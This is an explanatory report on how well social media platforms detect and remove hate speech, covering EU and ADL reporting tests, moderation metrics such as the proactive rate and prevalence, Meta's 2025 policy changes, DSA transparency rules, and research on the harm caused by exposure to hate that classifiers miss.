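Several groups have tested platforms by reporting hateful posts and recording what happened. The largest recent test ran in November and December 2025 under an EU code of conduct, in which platforms promise to review at least half of the notices within 24 hours. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), 41 organisations from 24 countries sent 3,356 notices. The platforms removed 60.6% of the reported content and reviewed 57.7% of the notices within 24 hours.

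Some of the remaining content may have been legal. In the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), every platform tested except X disputed a significant share of its cases or classed them as errors, often because the organisation had used the wrong reporting channel. TikTok received 362 notices, 241 of them valid. Its removal rate was 67.7% for ordinary reports and 83.8% for those made through special channels, but these rates probably leave out the other 121 notices.

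INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, coordinated the test. Its *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) breaks down more than 2,000 of the cases by platform. Organisations sent "partner" reports through a platform's own channel for experts, which is separate from the DSA's trusted flagger system.

| Platform | Removed after an ordinary report | Removed after a partner report | Assessed within 24 hours |
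|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 62% | 67% | 77% |
| Facebook | 60% | 35% | 72% |
| X | 53% | 53% | 55% |
| Instagram | 39% | 17% | 82% |
| YouTube | 27% | – | 20% |

Instagram responded fastest but left most of the reported content up. YouTube gave no sign of having assessed 74% of the reports it received. The low partner rates at Facebook and Instagram are surprising, but the organisations chose which channel to use for each post and may have sent the harder cases through the partner channel. No platform removed any of the reported posts in Maltese, even when reporters added a translation.

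The platforms had agreed to take part in the official test, so they knew it was coming. The Slovak organisation digiQ had run its own test in Slovakia beforehand. According to INACH's *DigiQ's Report on Notice and Action mechanism under Article 16*, Facebook removed only 6.1% of the reported content and Instagram 12.1%, and neither reviewed any of it within 24 hours. Meta's rates were much higher during the official test, which suggests that it may try harder when the European Commission is watching. But digiQ's test covered only one country, and the summary gives no sample size.

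Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess digiQ's notices in 2025, according to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content up. Meta reports a median of 9.2 hours for legal notices across the EU. That figure covers every kind of illegal content and measures the time until Facebook first acted, so it may exclude notices that Facebook had not yet acted on.

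In early 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how Instagram responds to reports. ADL staff anonymously reported 253 accounts and posts linked to white supremacists, supporters of terrorist groups and sellers of extremist merchandise. After two weeks, Instagram had removed 19 of them, according to ADL's *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub*. In response to 20 of the reports, Instagram said it could not review them because its team was focusing on the most severe cases.

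The ADL then sent the whole list directly to Meta. According to JNS's *ADL says that Instagram removed just 7% of extremist content it reported*, Meta said it had removed more than two-thirds of the items before the ADL published its findings, and that some of the others broke no rules. So most of the items seem to have broken Meta's rules, but ordinary reports had failed to get them removed. The ADL chose well-known extremists, so the result may not apply to hateful comments from unknown users.

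EU residents can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech and disagreed with the platform in 1,006 cases, or 70% (*Transparency Report*, 2026). *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* (Davies, 2026) gives disagreement rates from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok.

People are more likely to dispute a decision when they are sure it is mistaken, so the 70% doesn't measure the share of all rejected reports that platforms get wrong. The centre also took an average of 65 days to decide a case, and by then most people who were going to read the comment would have read it. Platforms don't have to follow the centre's decisions.

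All of these tests begin with a post that someone has already recognised as hateful. On the invented site, the filter catches 420 of 700 hateful comments and misses 280. If readers report one in ten of the missed comments and moderators remove 60% of the reported ones, about 17 come down and the other 263 stay up.

### The proactive rate and prevalence

Platforms often publish a proactive rate. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, this is the share of the hateful content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. On the invented site, the filter removed 420 comments before anyone reported them and moderators removed 17 after a report, so the proactive rate is 420/437, or 96%. The calculation leaves out the 263 comments that stayed up.

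The rate can even move in the wrong direction:

| Situation | Removed before a report | Removed after a report | Left up | Proactive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers report one miss in ten | 420 | 17 | 263 | 96% |
| Readers report half of the misses | 420 | 84 | 196 | 83% |
| Weaker filter, readers report one miss in fifty | 185 | 6 | 509 | 97% |

The proactive rate is the share of removed hate that the platform found before readers reported it. It falls when readers report more of the hate, even though their reports make the site safer, and rises when the filter gets worse and readers stop reporting.

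On Facebook in the EU, software made 49% of the removals for hateful conduct, compared with 81% of removals under all rules. This suggests that removing hate is harder to automate than removing spam, but it doesn't show how much of either Facebook missed.

Prevalence is a better measure because it includes hate that nobody has reported. The platform takes a random sample of views, has reviewers label the content viewed, and calculates the share of views that were of hateful content. Suppose the invented site samples 10,000 of a million comment views, and reviewers find that 20 were of hateful comments. The estimated prevalence is then 0.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.09 percentage points.

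Since prevalence counts views, it gives little weight to abuse that few people see. If 100 of the missed comments were threats that only their targets read, they would add 100 views in a million, or 0.01 percentage points, which is too small a change for the sample to detect. Prevalence also averages over all users, so it can be low across a platform while a small group sees hate every day.

Prevalence also depends on the reviewers. Meta reported that the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because of changes to reviewer training and procedures. If such changes can raise the figure by about half, reviewers who don't recognise coded hate could make the figure for hate much too low. If the platform narrows its definition of hate, prevalence can also fall even if people post and see the same comments.

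### Meta's changes since January 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would use its automatic filters only for illegal content and severe violations, and would wait for users to report less severe ones. Meta also narrowed its hate speech rules. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes the new rules as allowing posts that target immigrants and LGBTQ people.

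Meta said it made the change because its filters removed too many harmless posts. Zuckerberg called it a "trade-off", according to The Forward's *Moderation cuts leave most extremist, antisemitic content on Instagram unchecked, ADL finds*, and acknowledged that Meta would catch "less bad stuff" in exchange for wrongly removing fewer posts and accounts belonging to innocent people.

EMARKETER reports that wrongful removals fell by half, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75% in the United States. But total removals, including those for hate, also fell by as much as half. If correct and incorrect removals both halved, the filters had not become better at telling hate from harmless posts. Meta would have been removing less of both, as a site does when it raises its threshold for removal. Fewer removals help people whose harmless posts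 stay up, but they also leave more hateful posts for users to find and report.

Critics object that ordinary reports don't work well enough to replace the filters. Responding to the announcement, the ADL cited an earlier test in which Facebook and Instagram acted on none of the antisemitic posts it reported as an average user. The ADL's 2026 test suggests the problem remains. After the cuts to Meta's moderation teams, one employee quoted by Harrison Dupré said it had become much harder for users to reach someone who could help with a difficult case.

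A Meta spokesman quoted in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) said that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms did not increase during 2025. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), prevalence also held steady in the first half of 2026, except for nudity and graphic violence. The report puts the precision of Meta's enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one in eleven or twelve enforcement decisions was wrong. Its summary doesn't give a recall figure.

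Steady prevalence is evidence against a large rise in hate across the platforms, but the rule change weakens it. Some posts that counted as hateful in 2024 no longer do, so Meta's figure wouldn't show a rise in views of those posts. Meta could settle the question by having reviewers label the same samples under both the old and the new rules.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, analysed a much narrower set of comments, nearly eight million directed at 100 members of the US Congress on Facebook in the six months before and after the change. Comments containing violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to ASIS International (2026), and hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

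CCDH found these comments with an AI classifier, as Particle News' *Meta moderation rollback linked to surge in threats against US lawmakers* points out, so the exact counts are uncertain. But the classifier's errors would have to change a great deal between the two periods to produce a fourfold increase. A bigger problem is that Donald Trump returned to the presidency in the same month as Meta's announcement, so people might have directed more abuse at politicians even if Meta had changed nothing. The study can't separate that effect from the effect of weaker moderation.

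CCDH and Meta could both be right, because comments on 100 politicians make up a tiny share of what people see on Facebook. Abuse in those comments could quadruple without noticeably changing the overall prevalence of abuse on the platform.

### What the law makes platforms report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content easily, handle complaints about their decisions and publish regular reports on their moderation. It doesn't require them to search everything users post for illegal content. The largest platforms must publish their reports twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. In October 2025, the Commission accused Meta of failing to give users an easy way to flag illegal content on Facebook and Instagram, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta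 of failing to police illegal content online* (2025).

Much hateful content is legal, so a platform's own rules usually matter more than the law. According to European Commission figures cited in *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* (Stieffatre), platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. A platform that narrows what its terms prohibit can therefore leave up more hate without breaking the law.

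The DSA requires the reports to give accuracy indicators and a "possible rate of error" for automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break down the indicators by language. For the first half of 2025, Meta met this requirement with an "automation overturn rate", the share of items removed or otherwise acted on by its software that Meta later restored. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary posts and comments on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese.

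The overturn rate covers only false positives that Meta later corrected. A filter that correctly removed ten of the invented site's 700 hateful comments and nothing else would have an overturn rate of 0%, despite missing the other 690. Both kinds of error matter in Maltese, where Meta reversed about a quarter of its software's removals and the organisations in the EU test couldn't get a single hateful post taken down.

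A newer EU regulation also requires platforms to report "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and to explain how they calculated the figures, as quoted in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026). The first reports in this format were due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. A platform can't calculate recall from its removals alone, so its figure will include hate that nobody reported only if it also checked a sample of the content its software left up.

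## What unflagged hate does to the people exposed to it

Even a complete recall figure wouldn't measure the harm done by the hateful comments a filter missed. That harm depends partly on who reads them. For example, someone might reply to a Muslim woman that people like her don't belong in the country. As the direct target, she may fear for her safety. Other Muslims who read the reply may feel unwelcome because it attacks their group. Bystanders may come to think worse of Muslims, or they may forget the reply within seconds.

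Research on exposure to hate has mostly studied people whom the hate doesn't target. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies published up to 2021, only 10 of which clearly exposed members of a minority to hate.

### How many people see hate and how many receive it

For Ofcom's *Experiences of hateful content* (2026), the UK's communications regulator had YouGov survey 4,443 adults in February 2026 about hateful content they had seen online in the past year. Among internet users, 77% had seen some, and 58% saw it every week. The most common target was asylum seekers, with 65% having seen hate towards them. People were more likely to see hate against their own group:

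| Content | Seen by | Share | Comparison group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist | Minority ethnic adults | 69% | Other adults | 57% |
| Homophobic | LGBTQ+ adults | 78% | Other adults | 47% |
| Transphobic | LGBTQ+ adults | 78% | Other adults | 50% |
| Sexist | Women | 61% | Men | 53% |

LGBTQ+ adults may see more homophobia because people send it to them or because they follow accounts that attract it. They may also recognise homophobic remarks that others miss. The survey can't separate these explanations, and someone who doesn't recognise a coded attack won't report seeing it.

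All of this content stayed up long enough for someone to read it, but it wasn't all missed by a classifier. Platforms' rules allow some of it, and moderators may have removed some later.

Fewer people are targets themselves. In an Anti-Defamation League survey of Americans, 56% said they had experienced hate or harassment in their lifetime (ADL, 2024). The Jerusalem Post reports that the survey covered 2,479 adults and 532 teenagers, and that LGBTQ+ people experienced the most harassment. The share reporting severe harassment in the past year rose from 18% in 2023 to 22% in 2024, and ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024) connects the rise with the surge in antisemitism after Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023.

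The 56% includes harassment unrelated to identity, so it isn't a rate of hate speech. It also can't be compared with Ofcom's 77%, which is about seeing hate in a single year. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) complain in *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms* that research on online harms lacks a practical standard measure.

### Experiments on mood and attitudes

An experiment can show that hateful content causes a change because researchers randomly choose who sees it. Madriaza and colleagues combined the results of such experiments and, separately, of surveys that compare people who report different amounts of exposure. They express each result as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

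| Outcome | Design | Studies (people) | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | Experiments | 2 (187) | 1.11 | 0.80 to 1.42 |
| Negative attitudes towards the group | Experiments | 8 (1,803) | 0.41 | 0.01 to 0.82 |
| Negative stereotypes | Experiments | 9 (1,932) | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.59 |
| Trust between groups | Experiments | 2 (248) | −0.31 | −0.56 to −0.06 |
| Support for political violence | Experiments | 2 (373) | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.28 |
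| Depressive symptoms | Surveys | 5 (1,933) | 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.53 |
| Life satisfaction | Surveys | 3 (1,809) | −0.19 | −0.28 to −0.09 |

Taken literally, the first row means that a typical person who saw hateful content had more depressive symptoms than 87% of those who didn't. This very large effect comes from just two studies. One involved Black Americans, and the other compared gay and straight men, used traditional media and did not assign people at random. Experiments like these usually measure mood soon after a single exposure, so they can't show that hate speech causes lasting depression.

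The review's conclusion that exposure "leads to negative attitudes" is too confident. Leaving out one study lowers *d* from 0.41 to 0.19, and the interval then includes zero. Studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published in a journal. When the team used a standard method to estimate what was missing, *d* fell to −0.11, with an interval from −0.55 to 0.32, though the team acknowledges that the method is unreliable with only eight studies.

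In other experiments, exposure to hate also had no clear effect on how much discrimination minorities perceived, or on negative emotions towards the groups under attack. In one small experiment with 75 people, it even reduced the intention to discriminate.

The review lists a *d* of −5.5 for support for free speech and −2.9 for general trust, each from a single study. Effects that large are almost unheard of in this kind of research, so the team may have converted some results incorrectly.

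### Following the same people over time

Some of the best evidence on direct targets comes from a diary study, *Adolescents’ Daily Race-Related Online Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (Tynes, McGee and English, 2025). In December 2020, 141 Black adolescents in the United States completed a short daily survey for a week. On average, they reported 1.4 experiences of online racial discrimination a day, such as someone doctoring a photo of them to demean their race.

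After a day with more discrimination, adolescents tended to have more depressive symptoms (a coefficient of 0.30, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.48) and more anxiety (0.19, from 0.01 to 0.38). The analysis compares each adolescent with themselves on other days and accounts for the previous day's symptoms, so lasting differences between them, such as poverty or a difficult family, can't explain the result. But a fight at school might lead to both online insults and a bad mood the next day.

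The team also asked about positive experiences, such as seeing a kind comment about Black people, and found no significant association with mental health. But the coefficient for anxiety was 0.06, the same as for seeing traumatic events such as a video of a police killing. The association with traumatic events was significant only because its interval, from 0.01 to 0.11, narrowly excluded zero. The evidence is much clearer for direct discrimination than for upsetting things the adolescents only saw.

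A week is also too short to show lasting harm. *Identifying online racism* (Gibson, Knox and colleagues, 2026), a longitudinal study of 135 Black adolescents, describes the short-term effects as well documented but the long-term effects on depressive symptoms as poorly understood.

### What surveys add

The survey associations in the table could run in either direction. Seeing hate may make people depressed, but depressed people may also spend more time online or notice hostility more. It is also hard to separate direct targets from people who only read hateful comments in surveys. In three of the surveys that Madriaza and colleagues combined, people who saw more hate were much more likely to have been targets of it, with a *d* of 0.72.

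Madriaza and colleagues cite a review by John and others in which young victims of cyberbullying were 2.35 times as likely as others to harm themselves and 2.57 times as likely to attempt suicide. Cyberbullying usually comes from people the victim knows and need not involve the victim's identity, so these figures may not apply to hateful comments from strangers.

### Withdrawal and self-censorship

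People may respond to hate by posting less or hiding who they are. In the ADL survey, 41% said they had changed their online behaviour to avoid being recognised as Jewish, though it is unclear from the press release whether this means 41% of all Jewish respondents or only of those recently harassed. The survey also took place about four months after the October 2023 attack, when antisemitism was rising offline too, so some respondents may have been reacting to that.

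An experiment by the economist Rafael Jiménez Durán gives better evidence that moderation affects whether targets take part. He found that reporting hateful posts made the people they attacked more active on the platform, but didn't make the people who posted them less active or less likely to post hate again, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022). If so, a missed attack that nobody reports may leave its target less active than they would have been if someone had reported it.

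Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, had a similar effect on a larger scale. It threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove hateful content promptly. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) compared web traffic in Germany with traffic in other Western countries, and platforms covered by the law with similar ones it didn't cover. They estimate that the law gave the affected platforms 8.1% more users. This fits the idea that hate keeps some people away, but traffic data can't show whether the new users belonged to the groups the hate targeted.

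### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people in the United States, mostly through Twitter advertisements. They all installed a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen half of them, without telling them, and did so for six weeks. It relied mainly on Detoxify and hid text with a toxicity score above 0.3.

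The extension hid about 7% of posts and comments, which lowered the average toxicity score of what people saw by 73%. The main effects were:

| Measure | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9.2% | no clear change | −6.8% |
| Advertisements offered | −27% | −5.7% | not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | no clear change |

Participants spent only 1.3 minutes less a day on Facebook, and 1.8 minutes more on other sites such as Reddit. The results for time and advertising are also somewhat fragile. With more cautious margins of error, the drop in overall engagement across the three platforms is significant only at the 10% level.

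This complicates the assumption in Jigsaw's definition that toxic comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues argue in their 2026 review that the same comment can repel some readers and engage others, so its effect doesn't depend on the text alone.

#### Less time is not the same as less harm

People may spend longer on a site because of posts they would rather not have seen. To test this, the team ran a second experiment with 4,120 people, some of whom saw more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was only suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts without profanity than to read similar neutral ones. Profanity without hate did not raise the amount they wanted, and people found profane posts more entertaining than similar clean ones.

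These results suggest that hate bothers readers more than swearing does. If so, a classifier that responds mainly to profanity would remove posts that many readers don't mind and miss some hateful posts that upset them.

The browser experiment found no significant change in well-being, but only 384 participants could be matched to the final survey. A sample of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.29 standard deviations or more, so the experiment would usually have missed an effect as small as the one in the review for life satisfaction (*d* = −0.19).

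The extension also didn't hide hate that Detoxify missed. If Detoxify gave a coded attack on immigrants a score of 0.1, both groups saw it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing the toxicity that a classifier catches, and the effect of unflagged hate could be quite different.

#### What platforms stand to gain or lose

ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that social media companies earn money when users see and click on advertisements. If hiding toxic posts means people see fewer advertisements, a platform has a financial reason not to search thoroughly for the posts its filters miss.

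A much larger experiment in India, with 8 million users, seems to support this but is harder to interpret. Kalra (2025) replaced the personalised feed of a TikTok-like platform with random posts. Exposure to toxic posts, mainly hate against minorities, fell by 27%, and use of the platform fell by 35%. Random posts also match users' other interests less well, so most of the lost use may have nothing to do with toxicity.

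In Germany, however, platforms gained users when they had to moderate more. Both findings can be true if toxic posts hold the attention of people already on a platform but discourage others from joining. The financial effect of removing more hate would then depend on which group is larger, which a six-week experiment with existing users can't measure.

### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Violence affects far fewer people than hateful comments do, but it harms them much more. The best-known study, *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019), covers 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany between January 2015 and February 2017, including assault, arson and property damage. Müller and Schwarz counted the weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party, and calculated the share of residents active on that page in each of 4,466 municipalities.

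Müller and Schwarz found that in weeks with many posts about refugees, attacks rose more in places with many AfD users. Such places may be more hostile to refugees and react more strongly to the same news. But the link between posts and attacks disappeared during Facebook outages and local internet outages, although local hostility presumably hadn't changed.

The outage test is clever but uses little data. Facebook had outages in about nine of the 111 weeks. Local outages covered only about 300 of nearly 500,000 combinations of municipality and week. The average rate implies about two attacks in those 300, or somewhat more if the outages affected large towns. Such small numbers make it hard to tell whether attacks really fell.

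Critics raised other objections to an early draft in 2018, after *The New York Times* reported that attacks rose by about 50% where Facebook use was one standard deviation above average. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) argued that the correlation might come from measuring essentially the same thing twice. The statistician Dean Eckles, quoted in Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018), found it suspicious that every robustness check supported the thesis, since good checks should push an analysis until it fails.

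According to Nieman Lab (2018), the researchers had no access to Facebook's own data, so they estimated general Facebook use from 21,915 people on the page of Nutella, the chocolate spread. That is an average of five per municipality. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that the researchers would have used local data on Facebook use if it had existed, and that Nutella's page was a valid substitute because its users had no particular connection to the far right.

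Müller and Schwarz later published the study as *Fanning the flames of hate* in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* (2021), with the outages still central to their argument. They claim that social media can spread existing hatred and turn some of it into violence, not that it creates hatred from nothing.

### Other evidence on violence

Müller and Schwarz also studied Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States. Akhtar, Hoang-Le and colleagues replicated their main result in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, finding that one standard deviation more Twitter use goes with 32% more hate crimes. The replication makes a calculation error less likely, but it doesn't rule out that other differences between places with heavy and light Twitter use explain the result.

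*Hate in Word and Deed* compared everyday incidents in the United Kingdom over time and found that anti-Islamic hate speech online followed Islamophobic incidents offline rather than preceding them. Madriaza and colleagues combined two studies of geographic areas and found essentially no link between online hate and hate crime (*d* = −0.02).

The NetzDG study is more relevant to moderation because it measures what happened when platforms removed more hate. After the law took effect, anti-refugee incidents fell by 1% for every standard deviation in a municipality's share of AfD followers. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, while attitudes towards refugees didn't measurably change. The researchers suggest that moderation made it harder to organise attacks. If they are right, the missed posts most likely to lead to violence are those that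 bring attackers together, which may contain no insults.

The study used Perspective to measure hate on Twitter and found that the toxicity of tweets about refugees fell by 19% among the users who had been most toxic before the law. Perspective's scores would also have fallen if those users had switched from slurs to coded language, so some of the drop may reflect hate that it missed. The fall in attacks doesn't depend on Perspective, but two of the three researchers also wrote the earlier German study, and the new study again uses AfD followers to measure exposure. A replication by an independent team using different data would add confidence.

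### Lost trust and the sense that abuse is allowed

Missed hate may also do harm beyond the comment itself. Ordinary user reports often fail, and someone who reports a threat and hears nothing back may conclude that the platform doesn't care. Hartmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that missed hate makes people feel less safe, lowers their trust in a platform, and can drive them away, though their 2025 audit did not test this.

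In a second experiment, Jiménez Durán changed people's beliefs about how much content a platform removes. This had no effect on their willingness to stop using social media for a while. But the result is weak evidence about how someone reacts when their own report has just failed, because a general belief about moderation matters less than a personal experience of it.

Visible abuse may also encourage more abuse. The best evidence is the hiding experiment, in which people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts that were less toxic. They may have learned that abuse was less acceptable, or they may have had fewer insults to answer. Their ratings of seven toxic posts at the end didn't differ significantly from the other group's, which doesn't support the first explanation, but few people answered.

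Studies of comment threads also find that hateful comments tend to follow other hateful comments, with a *d* of 0.51 in the review. However, the two studies behind this figure didn't account for other causes. For example, an article about immigration may attract twenty hateful comments whether or not the first one stays up.

### The missing link between miss rates and harm

Few studies link a classifier's measured misses to harm. The experiments on mood don't record whether a classifier would have caught the content, and audits of classifiers don't follow the people who read what gets through. One could write the harm from misses as

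harm = missed comments × readers per comment × average harm per reading

An audit can estimate the first number, and a platform knows the second. Nobody has a good estimate of the third, which surely differs between a direct target, another member of the targeted group and a bystander. A classifier with 80% recall may therefore prevent less harm than one with 70% recall if it misses more threats.

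A study could measure the effect of hate that classifiers miss by hiding it from some people. A browser extension would record the posts participants see, score them with an ordinary classifier, and use a more sensitive detector, such as a large language model, to find hate that the classifier missed. It would hide that hate from a random half of participants. For the other half, it would hide the same number of harmless posts, in case removing any post changes how people use a site. Members of the targeted groups would later label a sample of the posts, including ones that both systems had scored low, to check how much hate remained undetected.

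Participants would report their mood every evening, as in the diary study, and the researchers would track whether they posted less or left. The researchers would have to count attacks on the participants themselves separately from attacks on their group.

The effects of missed hate are hard to measure mainly because misses are rare in an ordinary feed. Participants in the hiding experiment were offered about 300 posts and comments a day, and the extension hid about 20 of them. If 0.7% of the 300 were hateful and a classifier missed 40% of those, the average person would see less than one missed hateful post or comment a day. Removing the misses would change exposure by about one twenty-fourth as much as the experiment did. If the effects shrank in proportion, detecting them would take more than 500 times as many participants.

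Researchers could reduce that number by recruiting people who see far more hate than average, such as LGBTQ+ users or minority journalists. The results wouldn't apply to everyone, but they would cover the people for whom unflagged hate probably matters most.
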